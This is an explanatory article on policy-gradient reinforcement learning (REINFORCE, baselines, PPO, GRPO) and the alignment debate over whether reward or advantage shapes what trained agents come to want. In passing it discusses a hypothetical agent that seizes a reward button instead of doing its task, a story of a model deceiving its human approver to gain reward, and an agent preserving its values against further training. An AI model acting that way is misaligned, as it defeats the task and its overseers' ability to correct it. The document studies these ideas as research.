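# Advantage or reward: which signal reinforces behaviour in trained agents

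## How does a policy-gradient method turn reward into a change of weights?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score for the result, and a training algorithm then adjusts the program to make higher-scoring behaviour more common. Jaeger and Geiger (2023) stress in *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody needs to know the right action in advance or have a formula for the score. For example, the score can be the running time of a piece of code, which an engineer can measure even without a formula to calculate it.

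Policy-gradient methods are a family of reinforcement-learning algorithms used to train game players, simulated robots and large language models. Most of them scale each change to the weights by how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted (the advantage), rather than by the reward itself. Some writers on AI alignment think this affects which goals a trained agent learns.

### The quantities involved

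Take a robot whose job is to tidy a bedroom. At each time step the *state* is whatever its sensors and memory register: where it stands, a sock on the floor, a basket in the corner. An *action* is one of the moves open to it, such as picking up the sock or driving past. The *policy* is the trained network that maps the state to a probability for each action. Its last layer puts out one unnormalised number per action, the *logit*, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

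$$\pi(a \mid s,\theta) = \frac{e^{h(s,a,\theta)}}{\sum_b e^{h(s,b,\theta)}}$$

Here $h$ is the logit and $\theta$ denotes all the network's weights. Sutton and Barto (2018), in the textbook chapter *Policy Gradient Methods*, call $h$ a "preference" and distinguish it from an estimate of how much reward an action will bring. A preference does not settle at a definite value during learning as such an estimate does, and only its size relative to the other preferences matters.

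The *reward* $r_t$ is the number given at a single step. Suppose the designer gives the robot 1 whenever an object lands in its proper place and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of rewards from a step onward,

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 1$ the robot's return is simply the number of objects it puts away from now until the episode ends. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training language models, notes that $\gamma = 1$ is also the usual setting there.

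Three expected quantities follow. The *value* $V(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under the current policy. $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect after taking action $a$ in that state and following the policy from then on. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Suppose the robot stands beside the sock and is equally likely to pick it up or drive past. If picking it up leads on average to 5 objects put away by the end, and driving past leads to 3, then $V = 4$, and the two advantages are $+1$ and $-1$. The advantage depends on the policy as well as on the room. A robot that picked up the sock every time would have $V = 5$ in this state, and the advantage of picking it up would be 0, even though the reward function had not changed.

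### One training step of REINFORCE

*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced the simplest policy-gradient algorithm and named it REINFORCE. A training step in its plainest form runs as follows.

The robot acts for one episode, choosing each move at random with the probabilities its policy gives, while the training program records every state, action and reward. When the episode is over, the program works backwards and computes the return $G_t$ for each step. For each action taken it then computes the *score*, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\theta)$. This is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the log-probability of that action would rise if that weight rose. Last, the program multiplies the score by the return and by a small step size $\alpha$, and adds the result to the weights:

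$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t,\theta)$$

With respect to the logits, the score is $1 - \pi(a)$ for the action taken and $-\pi(b)$ for every other action $b$. If the robot had a 0.50 probability of picking up the sock, picked it up and received a return of 5, a step size of 0.1 raises the logit for picking up by $0.1 \times 5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ and lowers the logit for driving past by the same amount. The probability of picking up the sock in that state rises from 0.50 to about 0.62.

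Backpropagation carries the score from the logits back to the rest of the weights. For a single on/off unit, Williams shows that the weight on input line $j$ changes by $\alpha\, r\,(y - p)\,x_j$, where $y$ is the unit's output, $p$ is its probability of switching on and $x_j$ is the activity on that line. If a line was silent ($x_j = 0$), its weight stays the same however large the reward. The whole network receives a single number, the reward, and the score determines which weights change and in what proportion. This matters for any theory about which computations inside an agent are strengthened by training.

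The logarithm corrects for how often the policy chooses each action. The gradient of $\log \pi$ equals the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$, so rare actions get larger updates. Sutton and Barto explain that without this division, an action the policy already favours would be updated more often simply because it is chosen more often, and could end up preferred to a better one.

### The policy-gradient theorem

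Why should this procedure raise the return at all? Let $J(\theta)$ be the return to expect from the start of an episode. Changing the weights changes what the robot does in each state, which is simple enough to calculate. It also changes which states the robot meets, and that depends on how the room behaves, which the training program does not know. The policy-gradient theorem removes the difficulty. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (1999), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved it in a general form, and the textbook version reads:

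$$\nabla J(\theta) \;\propto\; \sum_s \mu(s) \sum_a Q(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s,\theta)$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the share of time the current policy spends in state $s$. In words: to find the direction that improves expected return fastest, take each state in proportion to how often the policy visits it, and move probability among the actions there in proportion to the return each one leads to. No term for the change in $\mu$ appears, so the program needs no model of the room.

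Lambert's derivation shows why the environment's probabilities drop out of the gradient. The probability of an episode is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the environment's probability for each resulting state. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms depend on the weights $\theta$. Differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes the other terms and leaves a sum of scores, each of which the program can compute from recorded experience.

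REINFORCE uses sampled episodes to estimate the gradient given by the policy-gradient theorem. Averaged over many episodes, its updates point along the gradient of $J$. Any single update may point in a different direction, because a single return is a noisy measure of how good one action was.

### Subtracting a prediction

In the tidying example, if the robot drives past the sock and then puts away 3 other objects, the return is 3, which is positive, so plain REINFORCE makes driving past *more* likely. Learning still works on average, since picking up the sock gets a bigger push when it occurs, but this noise often sends individual updates the wrong way. The remedy is to subtract a *baseline*, any number that does not depend on the action chosen, from the return before multiplying. The table shows both updates for the robot, starting each time from even odds, with a step size of 0.1 and a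 baseline of 4, the value of the state.

| Action sampled | Return | Chance of picking up after a raw-return update | Return minus baseline | Chance of picking up after a baselined update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picks up the sock | 5 | 0.62 | +1 | 0.52 |
| Drives past | 3 | 0.43 | −1 | 0.52 |

With the baseline, both samples change the policy slightly and in the same direction. The average change in the logits is the same with or without the baseline, and a short proof shows that this holds in general. The baseline reduces how much the change varies from sample to sample.

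The original REINFORCE method already included subtracting a baseline from reward. REINFORCE stands for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor x Offset Reinforcement x Characteristic Eligibility", where "offset reinforcement" is $r - b$, reward minus baseline, and "characteristic eligibility" is the old name for the score. Williams allowed $b$ to be zero and also described using a running average of past reward, but his mathematics provided no basis for preferring one baseline to another.

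Sutton and Barto compared REINFORCE with and without a learned baseline in a small corridor where every step gives a reward of $-1$. Every return is negative, so plain REINFORCE makes each action it samples less likely, and it learns only because it lowers the probability of some actions more than others. It did best with a step size of $2^{-13}$. The version with a baseline used a step size sixteen times larger and learned much faster.

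A baseline can be as simple as the average reward so far. *Actor-critic* methods instead use a second learned function, the *critic*, to estimate the value of each state, and call the policy the *actor*. The critic starts out untrained and learns from the same episodes as the policy. In the simplest arrangement, the training program computes $\delta = G_t - \hat V(s_t)$, the return minus the critic's estimate. It uses $\delta$ to adjust the critic's weights so that $\hat V(s_t)$ moves closer to the return, and also uses it in place of $G_t$ to update the policy. After a run of episodes in which the robot stands by the sock and ends up with 5 objects put away, the critic's estimate for that state rises from 4 towards 5, so $\delta$ shrinks and the same outcome changes the policy less and less.

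Waiting for the end of the episode is often inconvenient, and the critic offers a way round it. Once the robot has acted, the program can ask the critic about the next state and compute the *temporal-difference error*, or TD error:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

The TD error is the reward just received plus the discounted value estimate for the robot's current state, minus the estimate for its previous state. If the critic is exactly right, the TD error equals the advantage on average; otherwise, the critic's errors carry over into the policy's updates. Sutton and Barto reserve the word "critic" for estimators used to evaluate the state an action led to, but the term now covers any learned value estimate used to evaluate outcomes during training.

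Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm of Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is the best-known actor-critic method and the one that early work on training language models from human feedback relied on. Several copies of the policy act in parallel for a fixed number of steps. The program then turns the rewards and the critic's estimates into an advantage estimate for every action, commonly a weighted sum of TD errors over the steps that follow. It makes several passes over this batch instead of discarding the data after one update, and here lies the danger, because repeated passes can push the policy a long way on the strength of a few samples. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between an action's probability now and its probability when the robot took it, and maximises the average of

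$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. An action with a positive advantage stops receiving a push once its probability has grown by a fifth. For the sock, that means at 0.6 if the batch began at 0.5. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run 1, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82 and the same objective without it averaged −0.39, a figure that one disastrous task dragged below zero.

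### What reaches the policy, and what stays behind

A policy-gradient method uses the reward or advantage to change the policy's weights, but does not give either to the policy as an input. Sutton and colleagues describe the policy as a network whose input is a representation of the state and whose output is a set of action probabilities. In Williams's account, the network takes in its input and acts before the reinforcement signal arrives to set the change of weights. In the language-model code that Lambert prints, the advantage multiplies the log-probabilities of an answer the model has already written. The robot's network has no input that registers the reward of 1 when the sock lands in the basket, but its weights are different afterwards. A designer can supply either signal as an input, for instance by putting a running tally of reward on a screen in the robot's view, but the policy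 may or may not come to use it, as with any other feature of the room.

The critic is normally discarded after training. A value function may help in learning the policy but, as Sutton and Barto put it, "is not required for action selection", so a developer can deploy the policy alone. In PPO for language models, the critic is another copy of the model with its own loss. Some newer algorithms save the memory this copy needs by using the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as the baseline. Schulman and colleagues, however, allow the policy and the critic to share layers, in which case a single combined loss trains both. Removing the critic's output then leaves shared layers that were trained partly to predict return.

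Lambert's *Lecture 3*, a set of slides that accompanies the textbook, describes the policy-gradient update as a product of two factors, one for which action was taken and a multiplier for how good it was. The slides list six options for the multiplier, from the total reward of the episode to the TD error, and the formula is otherwise the same for each. All six are calculated using reward, but the multiplier for a step can be quite different from the reward for that step. Suppose the critic's estimate is 4 when the robot stands beside the sock, 5 when it holds the sock, and 4 again once the sock is in the basket. Picking up the sock earns a reward of 0 and has a TD error of $0 + 5 - 4 = 1$, so training makes it more likely. Dropping the sock in the basket earns the only reward in the sequence, 1, but has a TD error of $1 + 4 - 5 = 0$, so that step does not change the policy. This raises the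 question of whether reward is still what reinforces behaviour when the multiplier is the advantage.

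## What does the claim say, and who has made it?

The strict thesis is that advantage, not reward, reinforces behaviour. No single author has set it out. It is a stricter version of what several people have written on AI alignment forums since 2022, many of them following the alignment researcher Alex Turner. Turner began with a different question, about reward, and asked whether an agent trained on it will come to want it.

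### From reward to the advantage equation

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (July 2022), Turner argues against expecting trained agents to be "reward optimizers", by which he means agents that reliably prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. A tidying robot like this would leave the socks on the floor if it could press a button that gave it reward anyway. Turner thinks the many people who expect advanced agents to turn out this way misunderstand what reward does during training. He writes that reward "chisels" cognition into the network.

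Turner gives the example of a human who presses a button whenever an AI puts trash in a can. At that moment the policy is probably computing things about trash, such as when to grab it, and the press strengthens those computations. The AI may later work out what the button does, but Turner sees no reason why it would then seize the button, because training has never strengthened a computation aimed at pressing it. One objection is that early thoughts about reward might be strengthened too. Turner replies that the same could happen to thoughts about blue walls if the room were blue. In 2025, however, he conceded that language models may already have thoughts about reward from pretraining. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected in a comment on the essay that deep reinforcement learning does typically search for policies that achieve a lot of reward.

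Turner's essay never uses "advantage" as a technical term. It comes closest in a footnote where he says he does not know how pleasure relates to reward prediction error in the brain. He writes that the choice of algorithm should not matter for the thesis that reward supplies local updates to an agent's cognition, as long as the algorithm computes its updates from reward. The thesis would then cover both REINFORCE with raw returns and PPO with a critic. He was less sure about what an agent ends up wanting, and expected the training setup to substantially affect which values grow. The advantage thesis can be read as one proposal about how the setup does this.

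On 15 November 2022 Turner corrected the essay. The first version had said that reward reinforces "antecedent computations", meaning whatever the network computed on the way to the rewarded action. He wrote that this was not true in general, and replaced it with the weaker claim that training makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He gave no reason in his note, but Williams's rule for a single on/off unit shows how the original wording can fail. A connection with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the action, yet the rule changes that weight if the connection's input was active, so training creates a new influence on behaviour. The same caution applies to advantage, because we can know the multiplier for an update without knowing which computations the update will strengthen.

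In September 2023 Turner added that the essay concerned policy-gradient methods without a model of the environment. By then he had turned to the multiplier itself. In *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, Turner and Einhorn (2023) blamed the advantage formula for letting one kind of reward strengthen a behaviour without limit, and tried a replacement. A footnote dates Turner's draft to the autumn, near the November correction. In their example, a model can finish a sentence with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for 0.5. Once "wedding" has raised the critic's estimate to 1, "party" has an advantage of −0.5, so training makes it *less* likely despite its positive reward. Turner and Einhorn still write that reward chisels circuits into networks, and do not claim that advantage has taken over that role. They also expect plain policy gradient to have the same fault.

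In an explanation for schoolchildren, Gwern (2026) describes one "brain" that plays a game and another, the critic, that learns to predict whether the player will win. Simple REINFORCE strengthens every neuron that fired in a won game, including those that did something bad. Training with a critic strengthens the neurons that fired when the player won despite a predicted loss, and weakens those that fired in an unexpected loss. Taken literally, this means the player learns nothing from a win the critic predicted. Real critics give graded predictions, so if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the critic expects 0.9, the advantage is 0.1 for a win and −0.9 for a loss. Gwern describes which neurons change but doesn't say what the player comes to want.

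### What shard theory counts as a reinforcement event

Turner and Quintin Pope started shard theory, a research programme that aims to explain how a history of reinforcement turns into values. In 2022 they defined a shard of value as the "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events" (quoted in the forum post *Operationalizing the definition of a shard*).

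An infant might happen to get a lollipop into its mouth. The sugar triggers inborn circuitry that strengthens whatever the brain was computing shortly before, perhaps including a response to bright red discs in view. The next red disc is then more likely to trigger that response. After many such occasions, the infant has a set of linked computations that lead to lollipops, each of which fires only in circumstances like those in which it was strengthened. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, an outside summary of shard theory on which Turner gave feedback, emphasises that a shard consists of computations that *were* useful for reaching reward in the past. If a designer replaced the reward function with one that never rewards anything, then under some algorithms the policy would stop changing and the agent would go on behaving as before.

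What counts as a reinforcement event is less clear. Some shard theorists describe it as something the developer hands out, which makes it sound like a reward. *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* also defines it as the assignment of a reward, but it is hard to say when two reward assignments are "similar". The post suggests substituting "RL updates". An update is a list of changes to the network's weights, which a program can compare and group with others.

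To group the updates, the post proposes a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns a dictionary of patterns and rewrites each item of data as a combination of a few of them. Trained on a record of weight updates, the autoencoder would find recurring patterns of change. Each pattern would be a shard, and one update could belong to several. The practical difficulties are large. A list of weight changes is far longer than the data these autoencoders usually handle, so both the stored updates and the autoencoder may take too much memory. Updates also might not break down into a few patterns at all. On this last point, the post cites a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning on language models changes the weights sparsely. The post ends by suggesting that someone run the experiment, which nobody had done when it appeared.

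Substituting updates for rewards makes the definition measurable, and it also changes which events count as reinforcement. The tidying robot received its reward for dropping the sock in the basket, but the step that changed its policy was picking the sock up. Only the drop counts if reinforcement events are reward assignments, and only the pick-up counts if they are policy updates. The same training run would therefore give two different lists of events from which to predict the robot's shards, and only the list of updates fits the idea that advantage reinforces behaviour.

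*Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* comes close to this point in a caveat. Actor-critic training strengthens an action if it leads to a state that the critic rates above the previous one, whether or not the critic is right. Some strengthened actions may therefore never have helped to obtain reward, and would not fit a definition that requires past usefulness. A commenter on the post wanted to give this more weight, and attributed their intuitions about what agents end up caring about to the difference between steering towards reward and steering towards "subjective value-increase". This is the closest any of these texts comes to saying that advantages shape values.

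In a separate discussion, one participant used the advantage function to reason about how an agent that wants to keep its existing values could do so. They argued that an agent that cares about dogs would not need to seek out ever more dogs. It could act in line with the advantage function its critic implies, which probably means seeing some dogs in the kinds of situation where it had seen them before. Someone replied that a separate critic would most likely give this "treading water" a negative advantage, so training would weaken it. Whether the strategy works depends on how the actor and critic are built and whether they share the same goals.

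### The exchange under *Models Don't "Get Reward"*

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), Ringer restates part of Turner's argument in plainer language. He argues that a model never receives reward, contrary to a common story about deception. In that story, a model receives reward when a human approves of its actions, learns that it can get more by fooling the human, and becomes deceptive for that reason. Ringer compares training to asking a hundred dogs to sit and breeding from those that do. After some generations the dogs sit on command, though none has ever had a biscuit.

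A commenter broadly agreed with Ringer's account but pointed out that it described only the simplest policy-gradient methods, not those with a baseline or a critic. Ringer granted that it did not cover all of reinforcement learning. But he held that in PPO and related methods, advantages and baselines do not change what the policy receives, because the training program uses them only when it updates the weights. He named the Decision Transformer as an exception because it takes reward as an input.

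The commenter clarified that although the policy may not see the reward, the value function learns from it and helps to determine "the direction and strength of the policy update". Both were right, because Ringer was describing the policy's inputs, to which a critic adds nothing, while the commenter was describing how the weights change. The critic can cause an update to make an action less likely when it would otherwise have made it more likely. Someone else in the thread pointed out that actors and critics often share weights, so reward can also change the actor without passing through the advantage.

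### How much of this is new?

The dispute over novelty was sharpest in a later forum thread. One participant expressed dismay that the alignment community had missed a simple reading of these algorithms, in which each episode's reward weights that episode's gradient. The participant cited Williams's 1992 equation for REINFORCE as evidence that this reading was available.

Another participant, who had worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI from 2017 to 2021, denied that anyone had missed it. People had been explaining policy gradients as "upweighting" successful episodes since at least 2016, and this participant's teaching slides from 2022–23 did the same. The participant thought people were instead confused because they inferred from "training selects policies for getting reward" that "the trained policy is the best possible at getting reward", or assumed that a policy trained on an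 objective must consult that objective when it acts. The reply was that someone can know the formula and still fail to reason with it, like an economist who understands expected utility and buys a lottery ticket every week.

Weighting the gradient by a multiplier is therefore an old idea, and so is subtracting a baseline from the multiplier. Turner and others added an inference from the update rule to the motives of the finished agent, and this inference is the disputed part. A third participant drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same formulas, observing that $Q$, the advantage and the TD error are estimates of how an action affects the sum of future rewards, not rewards themselves. On this view, algorithms that use them are meant to maximise that sum *more* consistently than plain REINFORCE does. If so, replacing reward with advantage would make training a better search for high-reward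 policies, which does little to weaken the link between the reward function and the agent.

The same tension appears in philosophical work on natural agents. In slides on what, if anything, a reward function corresponds to in people, de Font Reaulx describes two conflicting demands on reward. It should supply update signals, which requires something simple enough to be innate, and it should also be what the agent is trying to achieve. For trained networks, Turner's 2022 essay in effect drops the second demand. The advantage thesis also raises the question of whether reward itself meets the first demand, or whether a quantity computed from it does.

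### Three claims that can come apart

People discussing advantage tend to conflate three claims. The *update claim* is that the advantage estimate, not the raw reward, determines the sign and size of each sampled update. The *outcome claim* is that the choice of baseline or critic changes the final policy when the reward function is held fixed. The *values claim* is that the advantages an agent received are a better predictor of what it comes to want than the reward function is.

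Gwern's explanation supports only the update claim. The caveat about critics in *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* suggests the outcome claim, and the comment about subjective value-increase suggests the values claim. Evidence for one claim is not necessarily evidence for the next, as the example of the robot and its sock can illustrate.

The update claim holds when the robot chooses between picking up the sock and driving past, because subtracting the baseline of 4 makes the update after driving past lower the probability of that action instead of raising it. But the outcome claim fails if the steps are small and the robot keeps trying both actions, because it then ends up picking up the sock almost every time with or without the baseline.

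Now suppose the robot can carry the sock to the basket around either side of the bed, with a return of 5 both ways. A baseline of exactly 5 makes every advantage zero, so a robot that starts out equally likely to choose either side stays that way. Without a baseline, each trip makes the robot more likely to choose the same side again, and over many trips chance tends to leave it with a strong preference for one side. The outcome claim holds here because the final policies differ even though the reward function is the same.

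To test what the robot wants, suppose that it has come to prefer the left side of the bed and that someone moves the basket to another corner. If the robot finds the basket and drops the sock in it, the reward function was a good guide to what it wanted, and the record of updates showed only a habit of going round the left of the bed. The values claim then fails even though the outcome claim holds. If the robot instead goes round the left of the bed and drops the sock where the basket used to be, the record of updates was the better guide. The update rule alone does not determine which of these will happen, because that depends on what the network learned to represent and how it generalises.

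*peligrietzer's Shortform* gives a sharper example of the difference between reinforcement and values. The forum user peligrietzer describes trying ketamine before sitting down to study mathematics. The experience directly reinforced the computation that led to it, but left the user disposed against doing it again, because it also taught them what the habit would lead to, and an existing, stronger shard opposed that. The post concludes that an agent can explore fairly freely without its values drifting towards whatever proved rewarding. This is a first-person illustration, not a controlled observation, and it relies on a world model that learns alongside the reinforced habits. A bare policy network trained only by policy gradient has no separate process of that kind, so the case is more relevant to people, and to agents built with world models, than to the robot.

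The values claim is also easy to support with the wrong evidence. Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. An algorithm that worked through every possible state would find the drug and send the agent there, but a real learner that never tries it is never trained to seek it. This shows that a reward function can be a poor guide to what an agent wants, but it does not favour advantage over reward, because an untried drug produces neither. Separating the two would require agents with the same experiences and rewards but critics that had made different predictions.

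## Do reward and advantage give the same average update?

Reward and advantage give the same average update if the training program samples actions from the policy it is updating and subtracts a baseline that doesn't depend on the action taken. The update claim is about single samples, and differences between single samples can disappear in the average.

### Why the baseline cancels

Fix a state $s$, and let $b(s)$ be any number that may depend on the state but not on the action. Subtracting it from the return adds $-b(s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the update whenever the policy takes action $a$. The average of this extra term over the policy's actions is zero, because

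$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a \mid s) = b(s) \sum_a \nabla_\theta\, \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b(s)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

In the first step, the probability in front cancels because the gradient of $\log \pi$ is the gradient of $\pi$ divided by $\pi$. The first step also moves $b(s)$ outside the sum, since it is the same for every action. This leaves $b(s)$ times the gradient of the sum of the action probabilities. That sum is 1 whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero.

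Thomas and Brunskill (2017), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines*, give this proof in one line. Setting $b(s) = V(s)$ shows that scaling the score by $Q$ or by the advantage gives the same expected gradient. The proof does not require $b$ to predict the return.

### Two actions at even odds

In Turner and Einhorn's example, a model ends a sentence with "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. Suppose the model is equally likely to write either word and the step size is 1. The score for the "wedding" logit is $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$ when the model writes "wedding" and $-0.5$ when it writes "party". The change in that logit is the score multiplied by the reward, or by the reward minus a baseline. The "party" logit changes by the same amount in the opposite direction.

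| Word the model writes | Raw reward | Baseline of 0.75 | Baseline of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "wedding" (reward 1) | +0.5 | +0.125 | −499.5 |
| "party" (reward 0.5) | −0.25 | +0.125 | +499.75 |
| Average | +0.125 | +0.125 | +0.125 |

The baseline of 0.75 is the value of the state, so the middle column uses the true advantages, +0.25 and −0.25. The baseline of 1,000 is far too large and would make the policy swing between extremes during training, but the average update is still correct.

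### Advantage without a critic

Plain REINFORCE never computes an advantage, but its average update contains one. Take a single state with a separate logit for each action, as in a lookup table, and let $\bar r = \sum_b \pi(b)\, r(b)$ be the average reward under the current policy. Because of the $-\pi(a)$ in the softmax score, every sample lowers the logit of action $a$ by $\pi(a)$ times the reward received, and samples of $a$ itself also raise it by $r(a)$. Since the policy takes $a$ a fraction $\pi(a)$ of the time, the average change is

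$$\pi(a)\, r(a) - \pi(a)\, \bar r = \pi(a)\,\big(r(a) - \bar r\big)$$

With only one state and one step, $r(a)$ is $Q$ and $\bar r$ is $V$, so the bracketed term is the advantage. For "wedding" the formula gives $0.5 \times (1 - 0.75) = 0.125$, as in the table. The derivation contains no baseline. The average reward appears because softmax probabilities must sum to 1, so rewarding any action lowers the probability of the others.

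*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) states the same result for problems with many states. The gradient for the logit of $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s)\, A(s,a)$ times the share of time the policy spends in $s$. In a neural network the logits share weights, so backpropagation multiplies this quantity for each logit by the gradient of that logit with respect to the weights, then adds up the results. A network's average update therefore also depends on the advantage, even without a trained critic.

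One consequence is that the absolute level of reward has no effect on the average update in this example. If the designer added 10 to the reward for both words, the samples would change the "wedding" logit by +5.5 and −5.25, which still average +0.125. (Adding 10 at every step of a longer task is different, because it favours actions that make the episode last longer.)

Actions that earn a positive but below-average reward also have their logits lowered on average, with or without a baseline. When there are only two actions, as with "wedding" and "party", the probability of such an action must fall too. With three or more, it usually falls, but not always. Suppose three actions have rewards of 1, 0.2 and 0, and the policy takes them with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. The average reward is 0.22, so the middle action is slightly below average and its logit falls by 0.002. The logit of the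 worst action falls by 0.154, which lowers that action's probability so much that the middle action's probability rises from 0.10 to about 0.107.

An action with a positive advantage can also lose probability, even in the average update, because the sign of the advantage determines only which way the action's own logit moves. Mei and colleagues use rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1 for three actions in an illustration. If a policy takes these actions with probabilities 0.01, 0.70 and 0.29, the best action has an advantage of about 0.33 and its logit rises. But the second-best action is so much more common that its logit rises about fifty times as much, and an average step of size 1 lowers the best action's probability from 0.0100 to about 0.0093.

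### Why "advantage rather than reward" can mislead

The update claim is true of single sampled updates. When the model writes "party", the raw reward raises that word's logit by 0.25, while the advantage lowers it by 0.125. This difference disappears when we average over many samples from the same policy. The claim that advantage reinforces behaviour and reward does not can therefore hold only for individual samples, or for training that departs from the assumptions of the proof.

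The advantage is computed from reward, so "rather than" is also misleading in suggesting that the two are rival sources of reinforcement. If the designer swapped the rewards given for "wedding" and "party", the advantages would swap too.

As training makes "wedding" more likely, its advantage falls from 0.25 at even odds to 0.05 when the model writes it nine times in ten, and to 0 when the model writes nothing else. The average update of plain REINFORCE, which has no critic, also shrinks over the same range, from 0.125 to 0.045 to 0. Reinforcement can therefore fade without a critic that learns to predict the reward.

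Nor is the true advantage always the least noisy multiplier. Lambert lists it as having the lowest possible variance if a program can compute it accurately, but this is not true in general. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give the baseline that does minimise the variance of an ordinary policy gradient:

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[r(a)\, \lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a) \rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a) \rVert^2\big]}$$

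The baseline $b^*$ is an average of the rewards that gives more weight to actions with a longer score, which tend to be the rare ones. When the two words are equally likely, it equals the value, 0.75. When the model writes "wedding" nine times in ten, the value is 0.95 but $b^*$ is 0.55. With 0.55 as the baseline, sampling either word raises the "wedding" logit by 0.045. With the value as the baseline, sampling "wedding" raises it by 0.005 and sampling the rare "party" raises it by 0.405, which again average 0.045 when weighted by how often each word occurs. The value is a convenient baseline because a critic can learn it, but policy gradient theory does not require it.

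### When the equality breaks

The proof assumes that the program averages over actions from the current policy, subtracts the same number for each action and doesn't change the result afterwards. Plain REINFORCE with a state-dependent baseline meets these conditions, but PPO doesn't because it uses a learned critic, repeated passes over a batch and clipping.

If the baseline depends on the action, $b$ can no longer come outside the sum. In the extreme case, the baseline is the exact expected reward of the action taken. If each action's reward is fixed, subtracting this baseline makes every multiplier zero, and the policy learns nothing. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018), in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that such a baseline needs a correction term, the gradient of the baseline's average over actions, to restore what the subtraction removed.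 They reviewed the published code for three such methods and found that the methods' empirical success depended on implementation details that introduced bias.

Language-model training often has a mild form of this problem. When a program samples several answers to a prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline, each answer's own reward is part of the mean. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) shows that this multiplies the expected gradient by $1 - 1/N$ for a group of $N$ answers. With two samples from the wedding model, the average update is 0.0625 instead of 0.125, because half the time both samples are the same word and the update is zero. Using the mean of the *other* answers as the baseline removes the shrinkage. The factor is the same for every prompt with the same group size, so leaving it in is equivalent to using a smaller step size.

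Bootstrapping, which replaces the rewards still to come with a critic's estimate of a later state's value, is a more serious problem. As Tucker and colleagues explain, a full return minus $\hat V(s_t)$ gives an unbiased gradient however bad the critic is. Cutting the return short and adding $\hat V(s_{t+k})$ gives a biased gradient unless the critic is correct, because the state the agent reaches depends on what it did. The robot beside the sock, for example, can pick it up and finish with 5 objects or drive past and finish with 3. If the critic's estimate is 2.5 for holding the sock and a correct 3 for having driven past, the average one-step update favours driving past. The critic's error makes the advantage *estimate* disagree with reward on average as well as in single samples.

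The proof also fails when the data come from a different policy. Suppose the model is equally likely to write "wedding" or "party", but the program trains it on text from an older version that wrote "party" nine times in ten. With raw reward, the average change in the "wedding" logit is $0.1 \times 0.5 - 0.9 \times 0.25 = -0.175$. With a baseline of 0.75, it is +0.125. The two schemes push the model in opposite directions on average because the average score is no longer zero and points towards whatever the old policy did most. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) describes shifting the baseline off-policy as adding a term that trains the model to imitate the policy that produced the data.

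Weighting each sample by the ratio of its current probability to its old one makes both schemes give +0.125 again. But the ratios can become very large, and limiting them makes the baseline affect the average update again. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) truncates the ratios, and a negative baseline then discourages the policy from raising an answer's probability above a fixed multiple of its old value. PPO's clipping also depends on the baseline, because the sign of the multiplier determines which of the two limits applies, and subtracting a baseline can change that sign.

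Some programs, such as those using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), also divide the multiplier by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group. GRPO trains language models, and each group consists of several answers to the same prompt. For answers that are either right or wrong, let $p$ be the model's chance of success on a prompt. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups the division changes the average gradient from $p(1-p)$ to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so that training maximises $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. If the program only subtracts the mean, a prompt the model solves half the time has about 25 times the weight of one it solves once in a hundred attempts. If the program also divides by the standard deviation, the ratio falls to about 5.

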